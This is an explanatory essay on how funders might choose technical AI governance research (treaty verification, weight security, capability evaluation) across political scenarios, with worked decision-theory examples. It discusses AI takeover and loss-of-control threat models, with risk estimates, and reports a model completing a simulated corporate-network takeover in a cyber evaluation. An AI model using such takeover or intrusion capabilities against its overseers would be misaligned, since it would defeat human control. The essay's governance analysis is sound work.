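# Choosing technical AI governance research that stays useful across political futures

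## What technical AI governance research is and why its value depends on politics

AI governance means the processes and structures through which governments, companies and others make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. Much of it is law, politics and economics. Technical AI governance is the part that needs engineers, computer scientists and mathematicians. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". For example, if a law requires companies to report very large training runs, someone has to work out how a regulator could detect a run in progress. Research that makes AI systems themselves safer belongs to the neighbouring field of AI safety, and the paper counts it as technical AI governance only where it also supports governance.

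Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given enough hardware, without paying for the training. Compute is the hardware and processing power needed to train or run a model, and researchers usually count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Because that category is vague, regulators tend to use training compute as a proxy. The highest threshold in current regulation is 10^26 FLOP, according to the *Summary* (2026) of recent papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to frontier AI. Lead time is the time from starting work on a tool until it is ready and the people concerned trust it.

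### The field's founding catalogue

Reuel and colleagues describe three ways technical work can contribute to governance. It can identify where governments need to step in. For example, someone who follows progress in AI video generation can warn early about deepfakes. It can inform decisions, since technical details may determine whether a registration rule or a disclosure rule would work better. It can also enhance governments' options by making previously unenforceable rules enforceable. For example, a reliable way to test a model without access to its weights would let independent auditors check far more than they can now.

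The catalogue then sorts open problems by six "capacities", or things that people who govern AI need to be able to do:

- Assessment: evaluating what AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how they affect society.
- Access: letting outsiders study systems and the relevant data without unacceptable costs to privacy.
- Verification: checking what developers claim about a system's development, behaviour and safety.
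- Security: protecting the components of AI systems against theft, tampering and unauthorised use.
- Operationalisation: turning principles and legal requirements into concrete technical procedures and standards.
- Ecosystem monitoring: following how AI development and use are changing, and with what effects.

Assessment, access, verification and security each apply to four targets: data, compute, models (including their weights) and deployment. The other two capacities cut across all four targets. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the capacities overlap and leave things out, but other researchers have found them usable. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), a workshop paper on AI in diplomacy and statecraft, maps the shortcomings of testing in that domain onto the same six capacities. The workshop, held at a large machine-learning conference in Seoul, was only the second of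 its kind. Its organisers, Soder and Wei, note in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that the field still has no consistent venue.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether the proposals behind the catalogue's open problems are desirable or would work, so the catalogue is not a list of things to fund. They also do not expect a single system of governance to use all the solutions. Some of the aims conflict, because giving many outsiders access to a system makes it harder to keep that system secure. Many of the tools are speculative, and others are dual-use, such as chip hardware that would let a regulator see the largest private training runs but could also let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a short version for the European think tank interface, co-author Lisa Soder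 adds that a purely "techno-solutionist" approach is unlikely to succeed. The catalogue does not rank the problems, so a funder deciding which to take up first also needs a view of who would use the result and under what circumstances.

### Three lines of work, with a product from each

Treaty verification is the search for ways that parties who distrust each other can check that an agreement on AI is being kept. One idea is to tap the cables of data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe doing this at several levels, from single chips to whole groups of servers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, build on the idea with a design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a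 hash of the data passing through it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes at all and can't practically be used to recover the data. The auditor receives only the fingerprints, while the data centre's owner stores the data. Later the auditor picks some fingerprints and challenges the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, where the computation is re-run to check whether the declared work produced that traffic.

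The auditor can check a random sample of the records. If the owner has misreported a fraction p of them, k randomly chosen challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 challenges, an auditor would detect misreporting of one record in a thousand about 96% of the time, however much traffic the data centre handles. The scheme exists as a specification and a slow software simulation, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. But it also depends on guards or sensors that rule out any other channel out of the building, and on a method for exact re-runs, both of which they leave to others.

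Weight security is the protection of a model's weights against theft and tampering. A 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, set out five security levels for it. The report covers 38 distinct lines of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a standard for the highest level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assuming an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive weights in enclaves inside a network with no connection to the outside, and run only approved and signed code there. It would also physically limit the outgoing bandwidth so that an intruder who defeated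 every other defence still could not get the weights out.

The first version of the standard concentrates on buildings, hardware, and organisational skills because companies cannot add these at short notice. Thiergart and colleagues want a company to be able to reach the top level in 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They do not ask companies to adopt the whole regime today.

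Evaluation science studies how to measure what AI systems can and will do, validly and repeatably. Its best-known products are tests of dangerous capabilities, such as "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish the simulation. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute draws no conclusion about whether it could break into a well-defended system.

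### Why technical success is not enough

Each of these products could work as designed and still have no effect. Nobody can install the gateway device until two parties have agreed on a limit worth checking and the data centre's owner has let inspectors near its cables. A company that adopts the security standard must accept expensive buildings and slower research. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting of staff is enough against such opponents, and think that companies may need a government's help. A test produces a number, which has an effect only if someone responds to it by delaying a release, restricting access or repairing networks.

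AI chip tracking shows that a technical tool can be available well before anyone decides to require it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 of them were smuggled into the country in 2024 and 2025. In 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia introduced a tool that verifies which chips a data centre holds and where they are. The company did not say it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool until 30 November 2026, shortly before Congress was due to question its chief executive (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

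The feasibility of chip tracking had become part of the political fight over the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025 that would require chipmakers to track their chips. Its sponsors said from the start that the technology existed. In March 2026 the chip industry's association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately assured him the company could do it, as *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports. Foster is recalling a private conversation and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The company's announcement less than three weeks later makes his account more believable, although checking a cooperative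 customer's chips is easier than finding chips that a smuggler has hidden. By early December, congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it was not yet law.

Governments can also act suddenly and use legal powers in unexpected ways. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals. The Commerce Department had acted under export-control law, a use of that law which Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. A research team that had started work on a relevant tool on 12 June would have had nothing to offer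 by the time the order ended eighteen days later.

### Writing the value down

These considerations fit into one line of arithmetic. Call each described political future a scenario, s. The expected value V of working on a tool is then

V = Σₛ (pₛ × qₛ × bₛ) − c

where pₛ is the chance that the scenario occurs, qₛ is the chance that in this scenario the tool is ready in time and somebody adopts it, bₛ is the benefit if they do, compared with what would have happened without the tool, and c is the cost of the work. The sum runs over all the scenarios, which must not overlap and must between them cover everything that could happen. Technical success enters through q, and only as half of it: a flawless tool that nobody adopts has a q of zero.

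Suppose a team is considering a verification tool. The figures below are invented, and the units of benefit are arbitrary.

| Scenario | Chance of scenario (p) | Chance tool is ready and adopted (q) | Benefit if adopted (b) | p × q × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International cooperation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Race between states | 0.5 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Domestic regulation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.6 |

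The products add up to 10.8. If the work uses resources worth 2, its expected value is 8.8, nearly all of it from the least likely scenario. If the team starts late and the tool has only a 0.1 chance of being ready and adopted when cooperation comes, the top row falls to 2 and the expected value to 0.8. If the team starts early and domestic regulators also have a real use for the tool, with q at 0.4 and b at 40, the bottom row rises to 4.8 and the expected value to 13, even though a treaty is no more likely.

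The benefit can be negative, as the dual-use chip hardware shows, so a tool may do good in one scenario and harm in another. The terms can also depend on one another and on time. A working verification tool might make a treaty easier to negotiate, which would raise p for cooperation. But according to MIRI's summary, Peter Barnett's paper "The Closing Window" argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI at all as AI hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release more dangerous models. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and developing verification technology now. Even someone who doesn't share MIRI's wish for a halt can accept that b could be smaller for a late treaty than for an early one.

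### The usual pairing, as a hypothesis

People who think about these lines of work tend to link each to one kind of future. They link verification to cooperation, because parties to a treaty need to check compliance, and evaluation to domestic regulation, because a regulator needs something to measure. They link weight security to a race, because rivals may try to steal model weights. They also link a race to unilateral monitoring, which means watching a rival's chips, data centres and AI projects without its consent.

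In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) examined four areas of technical work and found that verification mechanisms may be well suited to cooperation between rivals. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their security standard mainly for a company close to automating AI research, with hostile states in mind. On evaluation, Reuel and colleagues cite a US executive order that required developers of the most compute-intensive models to share their adversarial test results with the government.

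*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is the closest published work to a full pairing of research with political futures. It maps about 400 research questions to the scenarios that raise them: a coordinated halt, a US national project to win the race, a light-touch continuation of the present, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It also has a separate group for research that is useful in many of these scenarios.

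The pairing implies that for each line of work, q × b is large in one scenario and close to zero in the others. If that were right, choosing research would mostly be a matter of forecasting politics. A funder who expected a race would fund security, and one who expected a treaty would fund verification. If it is wrong, a funder who follows it will undervalue research that is useful in several futures.

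There are already reasons to treat the pairing as a hypothesis. Barnett and Scher place questions about securing weights under both the halt and the light-touch scenario, neither of which is a race between governments. The testing commitments companies made at the UK's 2023 summit at Bletchley, another of Reuel and colleagues' examples, were voluntary. The AI Security Institute followed its report on Mythos Preview with advice to ordinary organisations on updates, access controls and logging, which they can follow without waiting for a regulator. The sabotage standoff fits the pairing least well. It is a form of rivalry, so weight security should be very valuable there. But Barnett and Scher argue that the standoff can hold only if AI projects are secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals out and still weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. Security beyond that point would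 undermine the arrangement that keeps the rivals in check.

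## How political futures are divided into scenarios

Researchers build political scenarios from what Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, calls strategic parameters. These are features of the world that largely determine which interventions are appropriate, workable or beneficial. Examples from Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, include the time left until AI transforms society and the difficulty of making AI systems safe. A scenario combines parameters, each set to one value, for example "transformative AI in about five years, several companies at the frontier, no treaty". Many authors add a story about how the world got there.

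A forecast is a judgement of how likely something is, and a plan is a recommended course of action. A scenario need not be either. They are easy to confuse because all three can be written as stories about the future. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, became known for *AI 2027*, a year-by-year forecast. The nonprofit's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has a similar form but calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction".

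Convergence Analysis recommends working with scenarios partly because forecasts about AI have a poor record. In a large survey of AI experts, answers varied widely and shifted with the wording of the questions. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that participants only narrowly beat chance, although a study of other AI questions on the site was more favourable. In another tournament, AI experts and forecasters with strong records still disagreed with each other about AI risk after months of debate. Scenarios let planners prepare for several futures without settling such disputes first. But few strategies work in every scenario, so planners still have to judge which scenarios are likelier, and any probabilities they use to calculate expected value are themselves forecasts.

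### How researchers generate scenarios

The simplest method varies one parameter. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, compared business as usual with human-level AI arriving in about 20 years and in about five. A common next step is the two-by-two grid, which combines the extremes of two parameters to give four scenarios. The grid is easy to reason about, but it leaves out everything except those two parameters. The axes can also be vague. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, places five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated its development is, and acknowledges that neither dimension is precisely defined.

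Each added parameter multiplies the number of scenarios. Hua and Belfield studied whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. They used four parameters with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations, and took the parameters mostly one at a time rather than working through every combination. Convergence Analysis points out that this approach can miss how parameters interact. For example, a planner who considers timing and safety separately might prefer AI to arrive later and safety to be easy. But if safety is easy, the planner might want AI to arrive sooner, because its benefits would also come sooner.

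Kilian and colleagues went much further, with 14 parameters and 47 values, or 15,116,544 possible scenarios. To narrow these down, they asked experts to forecast each parameter and used a computational method, General Morphological Analysis, to find four scenarios that matched clusters in the answers. This approach treats some combinations as implausible, but it brings back the original difficulty of predicting the future, because the four scenarios can be only as accurate as the experts' forecasts.

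Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of how 26 parameters influence one another and the chance of catastrophe. The diagram shows directly what a strategy would change, but only if its causal links are correct for events that have never happened.

Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason about at most four to six or so parameters unaided. Someone comparing a few lines of research therefore has good reason to use only a few scenarios, and to define them by parameters that affect whether anyone would adopt the results.

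### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher drew their four scenarios partly from other people's writing about where AI might lead. In *Off Switch and Halt*, the world builds the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development (the Off Switch), then later uses them for a global moratorium (the Halt) that could last decades. Barnett and Scher accept that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet, so they mainly ask that the option be preserved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes such a future in detail and includes the full text of an example treaty. It acknowledges that the treaty would give up the US lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information through verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

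In the *US National Project*, the US government restricts exports, helps companies with security and becomes heavily involved in AI development. It races to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than expert humans in all cognitive work, and hopes to use its lead to control AI development everywhere else. *Light-Touch* resembles the world of May 2025, when Barnett and Scher wrote. Companies stay in charge, while the government may require some security measures and buy AI for military use.

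In *Threat of Sabotage*, states hold back their own AI projects because they expect rivals to attack any project that looks dangerous. The attacks might range from corrupting a training run to destroying a data centre. The threat works only if each state can detect and stop a rival's dangerous project before it gives that rival a decisive advantage.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks. These include loss of control, in which AI systems disempower humanity, and lock-in, in which harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

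| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher favour the halt and rate it no worse than any alternative on any of the four risks. The ratings are their own judgement and follow mainly from the general description of each scenario. The ratings also depend heavily on the belief that superintelligence is very hard to make safe. Barnett and Scher write that Light-Touch can end well only if making it safe is fairly easy. A reader who thinks it is easy could lower the first risk rating for both Light-Touch and the National Project, and the halt would then lose much of its advantage.

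The ratings also describe how dangerous a future would be once it existed, not how hard it is to reach. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the report as showing that the halt depends on the fewest conditions. But the number of conditions is a poor guide to probability. A future that needs one condition with a 10% chance is less likely than a future that needs three independent conditions with a 60% chance each, because all three would hold about 22% of the time.

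The four scenarios can lead into one another. Barnett and Scher doubt that governments will stay out of AI development once it affects military power, so they expect Light-Touch to give way to something else. The US could start a National Project or join other countries in building an Off Switch, perhaps after an alarming incident. If AI projects have weak security, rivals could threaten sabotage in either Light-Touch or the National Project. That standoff might become cooperative, because states that let each other watch their data centres have already built part of a verification system. A National Project could also turn into a halt if its leaders decided that their strategy was too dangerous. An agreement could also collapse into threats of sabotage if one side caught the other cheating.

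Barnett and Scher group research that is useful on many of these paths under the heading "Understanding the world". This research covers the cost of running AI models, the world's stock of AI hardware, the attitudes of decision-makers in the US and China, and whether governments can control AI through compute. It also includes forecasts of model capabilities and the high-quality capability evaluations those forecasts need, so part of evaluation science is useful well beyond domestic regulation.

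Their list of the most important questions also does not pair each question with a single future. They mark security for algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods behind better models, as relevant in all four scenarios. They mark the monitoring of known compute, which includes checking for breaches of a halt, as relevant to the halt, the National Project and Threat of Sabotage. These marks show how helpful an answer would be in each scenario, but not how likely anyone there is to use it.

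### Plans ordered by political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, arranges futures along a single parameter, which is how much political will there is to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Each step down leaves less time for safety work. Greenblatt calls this time "lead time", but it is the head start available to a developer and has nothing to do with how long a governance tool takes to build. Despite the title, there are five plans:

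- Plan A: strong international cooperation provides about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and slow, controlled growth in what AI can do.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years for concentrated safety work.
- Plan C: the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on the problem, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way.
- Plan D: the company has little interest, and a small internal team with limited compute does what research it can and prepares for a plausibly safe handover.
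- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to increase political will.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. After weighing the risks against how likely each plan is, he suggests concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

The ladder makes it easy to see what more political will would achieve, but some futures don't fit on it. A government can care intensely about AI and use its power to race, as in the National Project. Threats of sabotage could slow AI development without much cooperation or any shared concern about safety. The 7% and 75% figures also cover only takeover, not wars between states or misuse by people.

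Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. Its recommended future is also called Plan A. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. They would then move the chips to data centres that each side could inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to work on safety. In the story, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

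Daniel Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. That figure covers more than takeover, so it isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 7%. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him.

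*AI 2040* sketches several alternatives, but their letters do not match Greenblatt's, so the meaning of "Plan B" depends on the source. In Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, Plan B is to sabotage China, Plan C is to use some of the US lead for safety, Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan S is an indefinite halt.

Plans A and S both require cooperation between rivals, but they need different tools. Under Plan A, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work inside busy data centres. Under Plan S, they would mostly have to confirm that frontier development had stopped. Alexander argues that going too slowly is risky because agreements decay. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. But in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of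 the authors replied that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

In the same discussion, a commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of new AI research, since an efficient enough algorithm could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Plan A would instead keep such ideas public, and its defenders worry that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to assess the risks. Tools for protecting algorithmic secrets would be central to the commenter's version of cooperation, but under Plan A they would often undermine the agreement.

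### Scenarios that overlap, follow one another or respond to research

The formula for expected value requires scenarios that do not overlap, but Barnett and Scher expect "some mix" of their four. A country can race against a rival while regulating companies at home. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 did a little of both, because it used export-control law to restrict an American company. Plan A is also a mix, since it requires an agreement between states that each assume the other will try to cheat, and each state would also have to regulate its own companies.

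Scenarios can also follow one another, so today's scenario is a poor guide to a tool's value. Suppose the world is in a race and has a 10% chance each year of turning to cooperation. The chance that it does so within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A verification project that takes three years could therefore be a good investment even though nobody would use the result today. Because a single history can contain both a race and a treaty, the sum should run over whole paths, such as "a race for four years, then an agreement", rather than fixed conditions. The benefit on each path depends on when the tool is ready and how long the agreement lasts.

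The research itself may change which scenario comes about, since a working verification tool could make a treaty easier to negotiate. Convergence Analysis notes that a parameter which is fixed for one actor can be a lever for another. For example, a small research group must take the absence of a treaty as given, but the US president need not. To include the influence of research in the formula, let uₛ be the value of scenario s without the tool, and let Δpₛ be the change in its probability that the research causes. The expected value becomes

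V = Σₛ (pₛ × qₛ × bₛ) + Σₛ (Δpₛ × uₛ) − c

with each pₛ now measured after the research has had its effect. The changes Δpₛ add up to zero, because any probability that one scenario gains must come from the others.

Greenblatt's estimates indicate the size of the new term. Research that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the risk of takeover by 0.01 × (0.75 − 0.07) = 0.0068, or about two thirds of a percentage point. That is a large effect for one project, and it is hard to find evidence that any project moves the probability by that much. The term can also be negative. Research on how a lead in AI turns into military dominance, which Barnett and Scher list among their questions, could make a National Project more attractive to the people who would have to approve it.

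### Cooperation, race and domestic regulation

Two parameters have the most direct influence on who would adopt the tools of verification, security and evaluation. One is whether the main rival states have agreed to limit AI, and the other is whether governments impose binding safety duties on companies at home. Together they make a two-by-two grid. Merging the two cells that contain an international agreement leaves three scenarios that do not overlap:

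- Cooperation: the main rivals, above all the US and China, have agreed on limits to AI and on ways to check them, whatever their domestic rules.
- Domestic regulation: there is no such agreement, but at least one leading AI power imposes binding safety duties on its own developers.
- Race: there is no such agreement and there are few binding duties, and states or companies push ahead for fear of falling behind.

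The halt and Plan A both fall under cooperation. The National Project is a race because the government uses its power over AI to speed up development. Light-Touch starts as a race and becomes domestic regulation once companies face serious legal duties. Threat of Sabotage also falls under race, but it fits poorly because the rivals are holding their projects back.

With these definitions, states remain rivals under domestic regulation, which affects the expected value of security work. The invented probabilities used earlier were 0.2 for cooperation, 0.5 for a race and 0.3 for domestic regulation. If a security tool has a q × b of 20 wherever there is no agreement between the rivals, its expected value before costs is (0.5 + 0.3) × 20 = 16. Assuming that security matters only in a race would give 0.5 × 20 = 10.

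The split leaves out how many developers there are and which country does the regulating, although a rule in a country without frontier developers may have little effect on them. It also does not easily accommodate a government that takes over its AI companies because voters distrust them. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement argued that this was politically plausible and missing from *AI 2040* as well. The split also omits the speed of AI progress. The first of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios is "The Plateau". If progress levelled off, slow projects such as treaty verification would have more time to succeed, but governments might also feel less need for them.

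## Robustness and regret: comparing research across scenarios

Even with three scenarios (cooperation, race and domestic regulation), a funder will often find that no line of work is best in all of them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in such cases, which differ mainly in how much they rely on probabilities. This difference matters here because nobody has reliable probabilities for the politics of AI.

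### Four decision rules

*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) develops a general theory of decisions in which the best choice depends on something unknown. In one example, a buyer must accept or reject a shipment of goods but can't afford to inspect every item. The right choice depends on the proportion of defective items, which the buyer can only estimate from a sample. For each possible proportion, a procedure for sampling and deciding has a "risk", roughly the average loss from wrong decisions plus the cost of inspection. Wald distinguishes a Bayes solution, which has the lowest average risk once the buyer has given each possible proportion a weight, from a minimax solution, which has the lowest maximum risk.

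When outcomes are measured as benefits rather than losses, a funder can choose by expected value or by maximin. A funder who maximises expected value picks the option with the highest probability-weighted total payoff. Maximin doesn't require probabilities, because the funder compares only the worst payoff of each option and picks the option where it is highest.

Minimax regret also doesn't require probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced it in 1951, according to the encyclopedia entry *Leonard Jimmie Savage*. An option's regret in a given scenario is the difference between its payoff and that of the best available option. The funder finds each option's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

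Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a procedure for testing and revising plans. Analysts start with a candidate plan and calculate how it would perform in many possible futures. They look for the conditions under which it performs badly, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They bring in probabilities late, if at all, to ask how likely a bad future would have to be before another plan became preferable. The aim is robustness, meaning acceptable performance in many scenarios, even if a different plan would be better in any given one.

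Expected value is easiest to defend when the probabilities rest on evidence and the decision is one of many, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. Maximin makes sense when falling below some minimum would be a disaster, or when an opponent picks the scenario after seeing the choice. Wald showed that a decision problem can be treated as a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. That is a reasonable way for a company to think about thieves who look for the weakest point in its defences. It fits research funding less well, because no opponent is choosing between a race and a treaty to make the funder's choice turn out badly.

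Minimax regret suits people, such as foundation staff, who will have to justify a decision to others who know how it turned out. It also suits funders who worry more about missing a large opportunity than about a low payoff. Robust decision making is most useful when people disagree about probabilities but can change the plan until most of them find it acceptable. They still have to agree on what counts as acceptable.

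### A worked example

The payoffs in the table are invented. Each is the benefit a fixed amount of work would produce in a scenario, adjusted for the chance that the tool is ready in time and somebody adopts it. The three lines of work cost the same.

| Line of work | Cooperation | Race | Regulation | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected value at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4.00 |
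| Weight security | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5.33 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5.33 |

A funder who follows maximin chooses security, because its payoff is at least 4 in every scenario. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same scenario. Verification has a regret of 0 under cooperation, 8 in a race and 6 under regulation. In the same order, the regrets are 6, 0 and 4 for security, and 5, 5 and 0 for evaluation. The largest regret is 8 for verification, 6 for security and 5 for evaluation, so minimax regret favours evaluation.

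The choice by expected value depends on the odds. Let c be the probability of cooperation, and let race and regulation share the rest equally. The expected values are then

- verification: 1 + 9c
- security: 6 − 2c
- evaluation: 5.5 − 0.5c

Security is best if the chance of cooperation is below one third, evaluation if it is between one third and about 47%, and verification if it is higher. If the chances are 20% for cooperation (as in the earlier invented example), 50% for a race and 30% for regulation, the expected value is 6.0 for security, 4.9 for evaluation and 2.6 for verification.

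Verification work could also do harm by helping a rival during a race, for example by exposing secrets. Its payoff there might then be −3 instead of 0. In that case, verification would have the highest expected value only if the chance of cooperation were above about 55%, and its largest regret would rise from 8 to 11. But on these payoffs, the disagreement about harm matters less than the disagreement about how likely cooperation is. The Kokotajlo team's range for Plan A has a maximum of 20%. Even if other forms of cooperation doubled that to 40%, cooperation would still be too unlikely for verification to have the highest expected value, with or without this harm.

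Robust decision making instead tests a plan against each scenario and revises it where it fails. Suppose the funder wants a payoff of at least 4 in every scenario and starts by spending everything on evaluation. This plan falls short only in a race, where its payoff is 3. If the funder moves a fifth of the budget to security, and payoffs are proportional to spending, the plan meets the target in every scenario, with payoffs of 4.8 under cooperation, 4.0 in a race and 7.2 under regulation. If cooperation and regulation are equally likely, spending everything on security would have a higher expected payoff only if the probability of a race were above one third.

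### Where the rules can mislead

Maximin compares options only by their worst payoffs. If evaluation's payoff under regulation were 500 instead of 8, a funder using maximin would still choose security, because its worst payoff is 4 and evaluation's is 3.

The option that minimax regret recommends can change when an option nobody was going to choose disappears. Suppose the funder learns that no verification team is available. The best payoff under cooperation is now evaluation's 5, so security's regret there falls from 6 to 1. Security's largest regret is now 4, while evaluation's is still 5. Under this rule, the funder should therefore switch from evaluation to security, although neither option's payoffs have changed. A chapter of objections to minimax rules in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) includes the complaint that such a rule "does not generate a simple ordering" of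 the options.

The choice of evaluation research is also sensitive to the exact scores. If security research scored slightly more than 5 under cooperation, instead of 4, its largest regret would fall below that of evaluation research. Few people could estimate so precisely how valuable a research programme would be in an imagined political future.

Savage's own answer was to use probabilities even without frequencies to base them on. In this view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and someone who can compare bets on a treaty already has one. In the preface to the 1972 edition, Savage calls minimax rules "ill-founded" and argues that they succeed only by accident or approximation. Savage's argument starts from admissibility, the requirement not to choose an option if another is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. All three lines of work in the table pass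 this test, but a funder who chooses verification is acting as if cooperation were fairly likely, even if the funder never writes down a probability. It seems better to write it down so that other people can disagree with it.

Giving every scenario equal odds is no substitute for thinking about probabilities, because the odds then depend on how the scenarios are divided. If the funder splits "race" into a race between states and a race between companies, and gives the four scenarios equal odds, the chance of a race rises from a third to a half. Security's expected value goes up to 6.0, and evaluation's falls to 4.75. The split does not affect maximin or minimax regret, because listing the same payoffs twice does not change the worst payoff or the largest regret. This makes them a useful check on an expected-value calculation whose probabilities are little more than guesses.

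### From one project to a field

So far the funder has mostly chosen one line of work, but a large funder, or the field as a whole, can pay for all three. If payoffs are proportional to spending, an equal three-way split yields 6.33 under cooperation, 3.67 in a race and 4.67 under regulation. Its largest regret is 4.33, lower than for any single line of work.

A split of 44% for security, 33% for verification and 22% for evaluation does better still, with a regret of about 3.78 in every scenario. Evaluation gets the smallest share, although it was the best single choice by the same rule. A funder who can combine options that each do well in different scenarios has less need for one that is tolerable in all of them.

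But if the scenarios are equally likely, the equal split has an expected value of 4.89, compared with 5.33 for security or evaluation alone. A funder who only wants to do as much good as possible on average would reject the equal split.

The result changes if returns diminish, so that the first researchers in an area achieve more than later ones. Suppose a line of work that receives a share x of the budget produces √x times its full payoff. Splitting the budget equally among three lines then produces about 58% of each line's full payoff, and the three contributions add up.

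| Plan | Cooperation | Race | Regulation | Expected value at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on security | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Everything on evaluation | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Equal split, payoffs proportional to spending | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Equal split, square-root returns | 11.0 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

The equal split now has a much higher expected value than any single line of work. The best split gives 22% to verification and 39% to each of the others, but its expected value is less than 0.1 above that of the equal split. So a funder who believes in strongly diminishing returns has little need to forecast politics precisely. The case for a mixed portfolio comes mainly from diminishing returns and does not require any special fear of bad outcomes.

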